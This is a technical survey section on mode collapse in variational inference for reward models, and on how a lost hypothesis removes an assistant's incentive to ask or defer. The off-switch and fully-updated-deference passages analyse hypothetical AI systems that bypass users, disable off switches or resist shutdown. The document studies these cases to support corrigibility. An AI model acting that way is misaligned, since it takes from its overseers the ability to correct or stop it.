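VPL predicts real users' choices modestly better than guessing. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested it on choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from PRISM, an international survey of people's preferences between chatbot responses. They kept comparisons on which several language-model judges disagreed. VPL predicted 55% to 57% of the Chatbot Arena choices and 58% of the PRISM choices, where guessing would score 50%. The median Chatbot Arena user had supplied only seven comparisons, which left an encoder little data for inferring that user's preferences.

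*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) tested VPL on six simulated control tasks with artificial users. In five, VPL predicted choices less accurately than a single reward function, by 1.4 to 3.6 points. In the sixth, a kitchen where one user wants the microwave opened and the other wants the kettle moved, VPL scored 50.4% and the single reward function scored 50.0%.

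In the kitchen results, VPL averaged 63% for one user and 38% for the other, with standard deviations of about 39 points across five runs. The average over the two users had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, because in each run VPL's gain on one user almost exactly offset its loss on the other. Since the two users disagreed on every test question, a model would produce this pattern if it gave both users nearly the same rewards and matched one or the other at random.

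Kalra and colleagues also describe posterior collapse in their own experiments, but their evidence for it is a different fault. The encoder's mean became "not a number", the code a computer returns when a calculation breaks down, and this stopped the training. They report neither a swap test nor active dimensions for the runs that finished. The accuracies are evidence that VPL failed to personalise on these tasks, but they don't establish that q had become equal to the prior.

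Their own method scored between 72% and 94% on the six tasks without using any information about who made the training comparisons. It finds the main directions in which preferred behaviour differs from rejected behaviour, then weights them using a new user's answers. This is consistent with the limits on anonymous comparisons, because the method needs a batch of answers from one identified person before it can personalise.

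### Telling the failures apart

Mode collapse, posterior collapse and a model with one reward function can all produce rewards that look certain, but they need different tests:

| | What disappears | Stated uncertainty | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | A rival explanation of the same data | Too narrow, around one peak | Compare q with posterior samples, or restart the fit and look for a different confident answer |
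| Posterior collapse | Differences between users that the model could have represented | As wide as the prior for z, but with the same rewards at every z | Swap a user's choices, or replace z with noise, and check whether the predictions change |
| One reward function | Differences between users that the model cannot represent | Narrows around an average as data accumulate | Ask people the same question twice and compare agreement within and between people |

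A better approximation helps only with mode collapse. If the decoder ignores z completely, a user's choices carry no information about z in that model, so the exact posterior over z is the prior. The collapsed encoder already outputs the prior, so its approximation is exact, but the model is useless for personalisation.

The swap test can't detect mode collapse. Suppose the writing assistant has seen ten choices of short, plain answers and its approximation has kept only the length hypothesis. If someone swaps the choices, the approximation shifts to a preference for long answers, as it should, but it still omits the possibility that the user cares about wording.

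## What does a lost hypothesis change in what the system does?

Suppose the writing assistant also tidies its user's files. So far the user has deleted only drafts that were both old and duplicated. The clear-out hypothesis, with posterior probability 0.9, is that the user wants old drafts gone. The archive hypothesis, with probability 0.1, is that the user wants only duplicates gone and would hate to lose an old original. The assistant now finds a folder of old drafts that exist nowhere else. Deleting it is worth +1 under the clear-out hypothesis and −20 under the archive hypothesis. Keeping it is worth 0 under both.

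With the full posterior, deleting the folder is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so leaving it alone is better. Asking the user, who knows the answer, is better still. With probability 0.9, the user says yes and the assistant gains a point. Otherwise, the assistant keeps the folder and loses nothing, so asking is worth 0.9 on average.

The hypotheses differ in two coordinates, the points for removing old drafts and the points for removing duplicates. If their peaks are well separated, a mean-field approximation will normally keep only the clear-out hypothesis. Deleting then appears to be worth +1, and so does asking, because the assistant is certain the answer will be yes. If asking carries any penalty, the assistant deletes the folder without asking. Under the full posterior, that choice is 2 points worse than asking.

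With a loss of 5 instead of 20, deleting is worth 0.4 on average, so an assistant that can't ask should delete the folder, and the collapsed approximation leads to the right action. But asking is still worth 0.9, so an assistant that can ask gives up half a point if it deletes without asking. The lost hypothesis changes the choice between deleting and leaving the folder only if the loss is more than 9 points, but it removes the reason to ask however small the loss is.

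The KL divergence for dropping the archive hypothesis is 0.11 nats, whatever the size of the loss. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani argue in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* that fitting a posterior without considering the decision and its losses can therefore be suboptimal. Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues (2020) warn in *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* that replacing the posterior with a variational distribution biases estimates of expected risk. In this example, the bias in the value of deleting is 2.1 points when the loss is 20 and 0.6 when it is 5.

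### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of choice to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. A robot is considering an action with utility U for a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

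The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. A perfectly rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is positive, which gives

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

The first quantity is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off. The second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once, which is the harm the human would prevent. For the folder with a loss of 20, the two quantities are 0.9 and 2, so Δ is 0.9. With a loss of 5, they are 0.9 and 0.5, so Δ is 0.5. After the collapse, P(U < 0) is zero, so Δ is also zero.

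Since neither quantity can be negative, waiting for a rational human never does harm, and it helps whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The benefit also requires the human's choice to depend on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would give a mixture of U and 0, and the robot could do at least as well by picking the better of the two.

### A human who makes mistakes

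Real people sometimes stop a good action. Suppose the user follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and so lets the deletion go ahead with probability σ(U). This user allows an action worth +1 only 73% of the time, and one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. The values are then:

| | Full posterior, loss of 20 | Full posterior, loss of 5 | After collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | −1.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
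| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational user | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wait for a user with β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Incentive to wait, rational user | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Incentive to wait, user with β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.27 |

After the collapse, the assistant has a reason to bypass an imperfect user, because any objection would look like a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot is certain of the utility function, waiting for the human is optimal only if the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for several models of bounded rationality, in which the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always sufficient. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the robot each observe only part of the situation,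 the robot may have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

A posterior with one peak can also lose most of its incentive to wait, if the approximation makes it too narrow. When the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²,

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices respond strongly to U. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections came at random.

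In the earlier example of two weights that trade off, the variance along (1, −1) was 1.90 under the exact posterior and 0.19 under mean-field inference. If an action's value has a mean of 1 and these variances, and the human is rational, the incentive to wait is 0.19 under the exact posterior and 0.002 under the mean-field one. Mean-field inference doesn't drop a mode here, but it understates the variance tenfold, which cuts the incentive about a hundredfold.

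Riquelme, Johnson and Hoffman (2018) showed early on how such errors affect control in *Failure Modes of Variational Inference for Decision Making*. In basic problems with quadratic costs, mean-field inference ignored correlations between hidden variables and led to poor decisions. The losses were larger in a nonlinear problem where errors in one direction were penalized more heavily than errors in the other. The uncertainty was about a model of the environment rather than a reward function, and the poor decisions came from missing correlations rather than a missing mode.

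In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its variance matched the correct posterior, so designers can't solve the problem by making every posterior wider. A larger variance gave the robot more incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Because mean-field inference can err in both directions at once, a system that used it could ask too many questions about familiar responses and too few about unfamiliar ones.

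### When disobedience is the right answer

A system can overrule its user without having lost a hypothesis. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. They prove that a robot choosing the best action for its posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the human makes mistakes. As the first robot learns more, it comes to follow orders only when they are optimal.

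This guarantee holds only if the posterior is correct. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model omitted some of the features people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a richer model.

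In the folder example, dropping the archive hypothesis has the same effect as leaving it out of the model, although a better approximation could recover it. The simulations don't test this directly because their reward was linear with a Gaussian prior, so the posterior had only one peak.

One of their results favours a cruder method, acting on the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the reward function under which the orders are most probable. A robot that does this takes the same actions even if it assumes the wrong β, while a robot that acts on the posterior mean may act differently. Computing the posterior more faithfully can therefore make a system more sensitive to errors in the model of human choice.

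### Errors in the reward model itself

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the proofs about deference assume the designers haven't made a mistake, although an off switch exists for cases in which they have. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which.

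In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The robot then values the risky option at 2 or 54, so it prefers that option to the safe one whatever θ is, and no order or evidence about θ can change its choice. In half of those cases, θ is 1 and the true result is a loss of 50, which lowers the expected score by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected score is negative.

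Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the designers hard-wire the robot to shut down when told to, the human can order the safe option first and a shutdown afterwards. A working robot then earns 1 point and a faulty one earns nothing, for an average of 0.9. But the hard-wired shutdown fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the off switch doesn't work.

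Like the faulty robot, the assistant that has lost the archive hypothesis can't be persuaded to change its choice. Exact inference would fix the assistant's problem but not the robot's, because the correct formula is not among the robot's candidates. Carey connects the two problems by pointing out that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Designers will therefore have to use approximations, and each one must leave the system able to learn whatever might turn out to matter. A mean-field approximation that drops a mode fails that requirement even when the code has no bugs.

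Another approach is to write deference into the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of specified utilities guarantees that an agent accepts correction in a one-round version of the partially observable game.

### Planning for the worst case

A designer can also make a system cautious without having it ask anyone. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. If v stands for the written weights and w for the intended ones, their model is

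P(v | w) ∝ exp( β E[ wᵀφ(ξ) ] )

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, and the average is over the paths that a robot following v would take in the training environment. Under the model, designers are likely to write weights that work well in training, so what they write gives little information about weights that make no difference there.

In the Lavaland test environment, the designer has in mind a map of dirt and grass, but the robot is later tested on a map where 5% of the cells are lava. The robot samples several weight vectors from the posterior, finds each path's worst score under any of them, and chooses the path whose worst score is highest. It reliably avoided the lava when its features identified each type of terrain. It did worse when it relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets.

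Mean-field inference would probably do no harm in the simplest version of Lavaland. Training gives no information about the weight on lava, so the posterior for that weight is the prior, and a product distribution can represent it exactly. In another version, the robot has two sensors that agree in training but classify lava differently, one as grass and the other as target. The training data don't determine how the reward divides between the sensors, just as they didn't for shortness and plain words. Mean-field inference could make that division look far too certain, or it could drop one sensor if the prior favored rewards that depend on only one.

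The worst-case rule rejects deleting the folder if even one sample comes from the archive hypothesis. Fifty samples from the full posterior have a 99.5% chance of including at least one from that hypothesis. A fully collapsed approximation never produces one, however many samples the assistant draws.

The rule also works only if the zero point is chosen sensibly. Preference data determine only differences in reward, so a designer could equally score deletion as 0 under both hypotheses. Keeping the folder would then score −1 under the clear-out hypothesis and +20 under the archive hypothesis. Its worst case of −1 is below deletion's 0, so the rule would delete the folder even with the full posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this problem and compare several reference points. In their tests, the average features of the training environment worked best, probably because the training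 and test maps were similar.

The worst-case rule can also be far too cautious because it ignores probabilities. If leaving the folder in place is worth 0, the rule rejects deletion when the loss is 5, even though deletion is worth 0.4 on average. It would still reject deletion if the archive hypothesis had a probability of only 1%, as long as that hypothesis appeared in the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

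Shah and colleagues show how badly caution can work when it isn't guided by what people want. They tested a policy that penalises any change to the features of the starting state. In an orchard where Alice had been collecting apples, the robot did nothing. In a room with a moving toy train, it broke the train to stop its position from changing. The policy had no posterior over Alice's values, so a more accurate posterior would not have helped.

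### Questions the assistant no longer asks

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be a better use of the posterior than avoidance. For the folder, a truthful answer from the user settles which hypothesis is right, so the expected information gain is the entropy of the posterior:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

After the collapse it is zero, as it was for the writing assistant's 100:0 posterior.

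Information gain also does not depend on the stakes. It is 0.47 bits whether the loss is 20 points or 0.01, while the value of asking falls from 0.9 to 0.001. A system whose questions take users' time should therefore rank those questions by Δ, or by some other measure of how much the answer would improve its decision. After a complete collapse, both information gain and Δ are zero.

The user may object without being asked. If the user with β = 1 notices the deletion starting, they stop it 27% of the time under the clear-out hypothesis and almost always under the archive hypothesis. If the user does stop it, the exact probability of the archive hypothesis rises from 10% to 29%, and the average value of deleting falls to −5.1.

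If the assistant refits its approximation to all the data, the clear-out hypothesis still has 71% of the posterior, so the approximation again gives it all the probability and the assistant tries to delete the folder again. If the user independently stops it a second time, the archive hypothesis reaches 61%, and the best approximation switches to putting nearly all its probability on the user wanting to keep old drafts. An assistant that updates its old approximation instead of refitting would never make this switch, because a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the user does.

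### A system that has finished learning

A well-known objection, associated with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that uncertainty about values gives an AI only a temporary reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI with three candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and U3. The AI has begun to act on U1 when it sees its programmers heading for the off switch, so it concludes that U1 is wrong and gives U2 and U3 equal probability.

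Suppose the best compromise between U2 and U3 achieves 50% of what is possible under either. The humans know which one is right and would achieve 70% by themselves, so the AI does better by shutting down than by acting on the compromise. But it may also be able to avoid the shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then act on that function. If that would achieve 95%, the AI resists the shutdown even though it is still uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the only source of information, but they accept that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

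How much this matters depends on what the AI would end up believing. Arbital grants that if designers could write a prior that reliably led to the true values, they could simply let the AI learn and act. The worry is that nobody knows how to write one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would still want to make paperclips whatever it learned about the colour.

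In the off-switch formula, the incentive to defer, Δ, reaches zero once P(U < 0) does, whether evidence or an approximation removed the hypothesis that the action is harmful. If evidence removed it and the model is sound, the action is safe. Mode collapse ends the incentive to defer before the evidence justifies it. Preserving every mode prevents that early loss, but it can't make a system keep deferring if its candidate hypotheses all leave out what people want.

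Some uncertainty will never go away, like the sign of the user's preference in the competence example. The smaller mode still matters in these cases, because a system that expects to learn nothing more acts on the average over its hypotheses. In the folder example, including the smaller mode changes that average from +1 to −1.1.

### Rules that raise or lower an uncertain reward

A restored hypothesis helps only if the decision rule responds to it in the right way. Language-model training usually maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, and β now stands for the weight of that penalty. In June 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derived two ways to turn a distribution over the reward r into the single number that this objective needs:

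optimistic: β log E[ exp(r/β) ]

robust: −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

The optimistic formula comes from a common Bayesian reading of the training objective, in which a response is optimal with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Averaging that probability over the posterior favours responses that might be very good, so the formula's value is never below the mean reward. In the robust formula, an adversary can replace the posterior p with any other distribution Q, subject to a penalty of β times KL(Q||p). The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards, so this formula's value is never above the mean.

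With β = 1, deleting the folder has these values, compared with 0 for leaving it alone:

| | Mean | Optimistic | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior, loss of 20 | −1.1 | 0.89 | −17.7 |
| Full posterior, loss of 5 | 0.4 | 0.89 | −2.7 |
| After collapse | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the optimistic rule, restoring the archive hypothesis lowers the value of deletion only from 1 to 0.89, so the assistant still favours it. Losses of 5 and 20 give nearly the same result because exp(r/β) is close to zero for both. For a loss of 20, the optimistic value turns negative only when β is above about 11. As β grows, both formulas approach the mean. As β shrinks, the robust formula approaches the worst case and becomes too cautious in the same way. At β = 1, it already rejects the deletion with a loss of 5.

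A common shortcut for the robust formula is to subtract σ²/(2β) from the mean, which is exact for a Gaussian. With a loss of 20, the variance is 39.7 and the shortcut gives −20.9, which is below the worst possible outcome of −20. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* finds the same fault in an example where eight of ten reward models score a response highly and two flag it. A system that keeps both modes can therefore still misjudge the action if it summarises them by a mean and a variance.

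The robust rule also can't compensate for a hypothesis whose probability is exactly zero. If the approximation leaves the archive hypothesis a probability of 0.9%, the robust value of deletion is still −15.3 at β = 1, which is enough to prevent the deletion. At zero, KL(Q||p) is infinite for any Q that includes the archive hypothesis, so the adversary can't choose such a Q, and the robust value of deletion is +1.

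## Which methods keep the second mode, and how can its loss be detected?

No decision rule can bring back a hypothesis with zero probability, so the approximation itself has to keep such hypotheses. As a remedy, Sheng and colleagues propose rotational variational inference, which searches for coordinates in which the modes differ along only one axis. A product distribution can then keep both modes.

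### Rotating the coordinates

The method alternates between two steps:

1. With the rotation fixed, it adjusts the factors by gradient descent to lower the reverse KL divergence.
2. With the factors fixed, it changes the rotation matrix in the direction that lowers the divergence fastest, then corrects the result so that it is still a rotation.

Sheng and colleagues tested it on two posteriors from mixture models. The first came from 1,000 simulated observations and had three unknown parameters. The second came from the durations of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. Its five unknowns were the mean and spread of two groups of eruptions, and the share of eruptions in the first group. As with mixtures of reward functions, swapping the group labels produces a second mode with exactly the same probability. The table gives the average probability that each method put on its less favoured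 labelling, over five runs:

| | Simulated mixture | Old Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean-field | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Rotational | 0.267 | 0.302 |

The rotational method kept both modes in every run but got their proportions wrong. Minimizing reverse KL does little to correct this, because a 27:73 split instead of 50:50 raises the divergence by only 0.11 nats.

The starting points also helped. Some fits began from an approximation that already covered both modes, with the first axis pointing from one to the other, and Sheng and colleagues then selected the fit with the highest ELBO. Mean-field inference collapsed even with two-mode starting points, as the theorem on separated modes predicts. The results are therefore good evidence that a rotation can preserve modes already found, but weaker evidence that the method can find them.

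In a separate test with modes at (−5, −5) and (2.5, 2), the rotational method started from unrotated axes and lost a mode. A suitable rotation would have kept both modes with a penalty of less than 0.1 nats, so the search must have failed to find it.

Sometimes even the best rotation drops a mode. Suppose two equal modes lie far apart along the first axis, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 within each mode. A product approximation can keep both modes only if one axis follows the line between them. It then misses the correlation, which gives a KL divergence of 0.83 nats. Turning the axes to fit one mode perfectly and dropping the other gives only 0.69. Keeping both is better only if the correlation is below about 0.87.

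Sheng and colleagues developed the method for two modes and left larger numbers to future work. The writing assistant's user might care about exactly one of shortness, plain words or worked examples. The three modes then form a triangle, and no rotation can place all three along one axis. The best rotation keeps two of them, with a penalty of 0.41 nats.

The rotation also takes more computation and memory as the number of coordinates grows. It has about 131,000 free parameters with 512 coordinates and would have about 5 × 10¹⁷ with a billion.

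### When the family contains the right answer

A richer family of distributions removes the limit on what q can represent, but the optimiser may still fail to find the best member. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* studies a posterior made of two Gaussians with unit variance, centred on opposite sides of the origin at distance R. The approximation q is also a mixture of two Gaussians, so it can match the posterior exactly. But gradient descent often ends with q covering only one mode, for two reasons.

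The first is mean alignment, in which both components of q move to the same mode. The posterior pulls each component towards a mode, while the entropy term in the KL divergence pushes the two components apart, with a force that shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. In many dimensions, two random starting points are already far apart, so the push hardly matters and each component goes to the mode on the side where it started. If both start on the same side, q loses the other mode. This outcome is stable only when R is above a critical value, because below it the push is strong enough to separate the components.

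The second is vanishing weights, which can happen when training also adjusts the share of probability in each component. Early in training, both components move towards the same mode. Once one arrives, the other's weight shrinks, and because its gradient is proportional to its weight, the component also slows down. In a ten-dimensional test, the second component recovered quickly at R = 1 and after a long stall at R = 1.9, but never recovered at R = 2.5. The stall lengthens roughly as exp(R²), so training may be unfinished even when the ELBO has stopped improving.

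Normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one, show the same pattern. They could represent both modes but lost one when R was above a threshold, and the threshold fell as the number of dimensions rose. A flow that started from a two-peaked distribution did better. In every dimension tested, up to 128, some random seeds kept both modes at every separation, so restarting with new seeds is a reasonable remedy in moderate dimensions.

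### Annealing

Annealing first fits the approximation to a distribution proportional to p^β, where p is the posterior and β is well below 1, and then gradually raises β to 1. In the café example with 100 visits, the posterior density at the two peaks is about 100 times the density in the valley between them. At β = 0.1 the ratio is only about 1.6, so an approximation can easily cover both peaks.

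*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) analyses a two-Gaussian posterior in 512 dimensions, with R = 3 and an 80:20 split between the modes. Without annealing, both components of q went to the larger mode. Starting with very wide components didn't help, because they shrank to their final width as both centres moved to the same mode. Starting at β = 1/90 and raising it slowly recovered both modes. While β is small, the entropy term drives the two centres to opposite sides, and the posterior then pulls each towards a different mode.

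The starting value of β and the time spent raising it have to suit each other. If β starts too high, the components don't have time to separate. If it starts very low but the total time stays the same, too much of that time goes on a nearly flat target that barely separates them. Fogliani and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of collapse, with one constant fitted to their experiments. For the problem above it gives:

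| Starting β | Annealing time | Probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1/90 | 25 | 17% |
| 1/90 | 50 | 1% |
| 1/9,000 | 25 | 40% |

They found the same trade-off in experiments with normalizing flows, including on a posterior with five modes. When the distance between modes is unknown, they recommend both lowering the starting β and lengthening the annealing.

Annealing can't stop mean-field inference from dropping a mode. When β reaches 1 at the end, the target is the original posterior again, and the best product distribution for it still misses a mode. Annealing also doesn't guarantee that the modes get the right weights. In their main experiment, Fogliani and colleagues fixed the weights of q at 50:50, although the posterior was split 80:20.

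### Naming the hypothesis

A designer who knows what the rival hypotheses are can include them in the approximation explicitly. Let k be a discrete variable that names the hypothesis, and fit a separate mean-field distribution q_k for each value of k:

q(R) = Σ_k c_k q_k(R)

The coordinates are now independent only within each hypothesis. In the café example, one product distribution describes a visitor who comes for coffee and another describes one who comes for pastries. Neither distribution has to assign any probability to a visitor who likes neither coffee nor pastries.

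If the fitted distributions don't overlap, the weights have a simple solution. Write L_k for the ELBO of q_k on its own. The ELBO of the whole mixture is then Σ_k c_k (L_k − log c_k), which is highest when

c_k = exp(L_k) / Σ_j exp(L_j)

The two café fits have equal ELBOs, so each gets a weight of one half. The weights are less accurate if the product distributions fit some modes better than others. In an earlier example, mean-field inference dropped a mode that held 69% of the posterior because its coordinates were correlated. With separate fits, that mode would keep 49%, which is still too low but much better than zero.

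This method requires one fit per hypothesis, and it still assigns no probability to any hypothesis missing from the list. If the fits aren't confined to separate regions, two of them can also converge to the same peak, which the formula then counts twice.

A language model can write the list. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train models to watch a person and output several possible goals, each with a probability. The training reward is an ELBO over the list:

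Σ_i q_i log[ P(actions | goal i) P(goal i) ] − Σ_i q_i log q_i

For a fixed list of different goals, the reward is highest when each goal's probability is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, which is the exact posterior restricted to the list. The second term, the entropy, keeps probability on more than one goal. Without it, the reward is linear in the probabilities, and the best choice puts all the probability on a single goal.

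Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulated homes, where a helper had to guess what someone was doing and fetch the right objects. The full method let people finish 19.1% faster. The gain fell to 10.3% when the model was limited to one goal, and to 5.2% without the entropy term. This is direct evidence that keeping several hypotheses makes an assistant more useful, although the test measured how quickly people finished, not how accurate the probabilities were.

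The entropy term counts entries on the list rather than distinct goals, so listing two paraphrases of the most probable goal earns a higher reward than listing that goal and a less probable one. A system that uses this reward needs a separate way to merge duplicates.

### Other divergences

Unlike reverse KL, the forward divergence, KL(p||q), severely penalises leaving out a mode, but minimising it can still give a poor approximation. For equal Gaussian modes at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), the best product of Gaussians under forward KL is centred on the origin with a variance of 10 in each coordinate. It covers both modes, but its peak lies between them and half its probability falls in the two quadrants where the posterior has almost none.

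Sheng and colleagues leave open whether some member of the alpha-divergence family, which includes both forward and reverse KL, would let mean-field inference keep several modes. If one did, the approximation would still give a lot of probability to reward functions that the evidence rules out, because the product form causes this problem whichever divergence is used.

Forward KL is also hard to compute, since it averages over the posterior. Expectation propagation avoids this problem by approximating the contribution of each piece of data in turn, but it can also drop modes. In *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, Stephenson and Broderick fitted a two-group mixture model to 100 simulated observations. When the groups' true means were 2 and 5, the method settled on one of the posterior's two modes. When the means were closer together, it settled between the modes.

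They explain part of this with a theorem about forward KL for a symmetric posterior with two modes. Centring q between the modes is at least as good as centring it on one of them if log q is concave, as for a Gaussian, but worse if log q is convex. The theorem supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because their q was a Student's t-distribution, whose logarithm is concave near the centre and convex in the tails, and because expectation propagation doesn't necessarily minimise forward KL.

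### Sampling

MCMC can also lose a mode in practice, because its convergence is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, cite a result that even optimally tuned Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves between two modes as poorly as a simple random walk. A chain can look stable and well mixed while it explores only one mode.

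A known symmetry can be used to recover one mode from the other. For their reference posteriors, Sheng and colleagues sampled only the half of the space in which the first group had the smaller mean, then added the mirror image. The same method would work for the café visitor, or for the user whose competence and preference can both change sign under a symmetric prior. It doesn't work when the modes have different shapes or unknown weights.

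Parallel tempering is more general. It runs several chains at different values of β and occasionally swaps their positions, so the main chain can move across a valley by taking the position of a chain on a flattened version. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, used 16 temperatures to measure how much of a 32-mode distribution an approximation had missed. After 3,000 steps the estimate was correct to four decimal places, but it took almost nine times as much computation as training the approximation.

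### Training models to disagree

For neural networks, sampling every mode of the posterior over weights is infeasible, but most of those modes are copies of one another, so missing them does no harm. A more practical aim is to find a few reward functions that fit the data equally well but lead to different actions. Ordinary ensembles often fail at this because each member has the same bias towards simple functions, as Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate*.

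Lee and colleagues' method trains several heads on a shared backbone. Each head must predict the training labels, and the heads' predictions must be statistically independent of one another on a second, unlabelled dataset that resembles the cases where developers will use the model. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature. Finally, they obtain labels for the few examples on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

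For the writing assistant, the labelled data would be the comparisons between short, plain answers and long, technical ones. Suppose half of the unlabelled comparisons are like these and the other half compare short, technical answers with long, plain ones. A length head and a wording head agree on the first half and disagree on the second, so their predictions are independent over the whole set. One label from the second half is enough to favour one head over the other, although a noisy user might need to supply several.

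If the unlabelled data contained only the second kind of comparison, the length and wording heads would always give opposite answers, and the training penalty would be as high as if they always agreed. The method also can't separate hypotheses that differ only in situations missing from the unlabelled data.

Each training step takes about twice as much compute as usual. In tests where the correct feature and an irrelevant one coincided perfectly in the training data, the method used four new labels and outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. These tests involved classification, not preference learning. The heads don't have posterior probabilities, so a far-fetched hypothesis can't be distinguished from a likely one without more labels.

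### Why draws from q can't reveal a missing mode

Many common checks use only samples from the approximation, q. Importance sampling, for example, weights each sample by the unnormalised posterior density divided by the density under q. If q fits well, the weights are nearly equal and the effective sample size (ESS) is close to the number of samples.

Suppose the file-tidying assistant's approximation, q, matches the clear-out hypothesis perfectly but omits the archive hypothesis, which holds 10% of the posterior. The importance weight is then 0.9Z wherever q has any probability, with Z the unknown normalising constant. A perfect approximation would have a weight of Z everywhere. The weights are constant and the ESS is 1 in both cases, so the weights can't reveal the missing hypothesis unless Z is known.

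Xu confirmed this with a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions. An approximation equal to one of the Gaussians had an ESS of about 0.99 but missed 87% of the probability. Trained normalizing flows that covered two of the eight had an ESS between 0.91 and 0.97 and missed 78% to 87% of it.

The average importance weight is more useful if a separate method can estimate Z. Xu proves that this average equals Z times the share of the posterior in the regions that q covers, so comparing it with Z reveals the missing share. But the comparison fails when q covers every mode in the wrong proportions, because the average weight is then exactly Z. ESS does respond to wrong proportions, so the two checks detect different faults. Xu built approximations with known faults to show this:

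| Fault in q | True missing probability | ESS | Missing share from comparison with Z | Mode-search check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of eight modes dropped | 0.104 | 1.000 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| All eight modes kept, wrong proportions | 0.180 | 0.843 | 0.003 | 0.179 |
| All 32 modes kept, wrong proportions | 0.637 | 0.144 | 0.005 | 0.639 |

Missing probability here is the total by which q underweights the modes it gives too little to.

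### Searching outside q

The mode-search check in the last column looks for peaks in the posterior itself. It starts an optimiser from many scattered points and merges the runs that reach the same peak. A Laplace approximation at each peak estimates how much probability that mode holds. The check then compares this estimate with the share of samples from q that fall near the peak. In the café example, the search would find the coffee and pastry peaks and give each half the probability. If all the samples from q were near coffee, the missing probability would be 0.5.

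On three test distributions in 16 dimensions, the check took 2.7% as long as training the approximation, and its average error was between 0.001 and 0.018. The check takes longer with more coordinates because of the Hessian, and Xu estimates that it would take as long as training at about 700 dimensions.

It also needs peaks with measurable curvature. On a cluster of 13 atoms, the basic formula failed because moving or rotating the whole cluster doesn't change its energy, which leaves six flat directions. A flat ridge of equally probable reward functions would cause the same failure. For a neural reward model, the search would mostly find the same function with its weights reordered.

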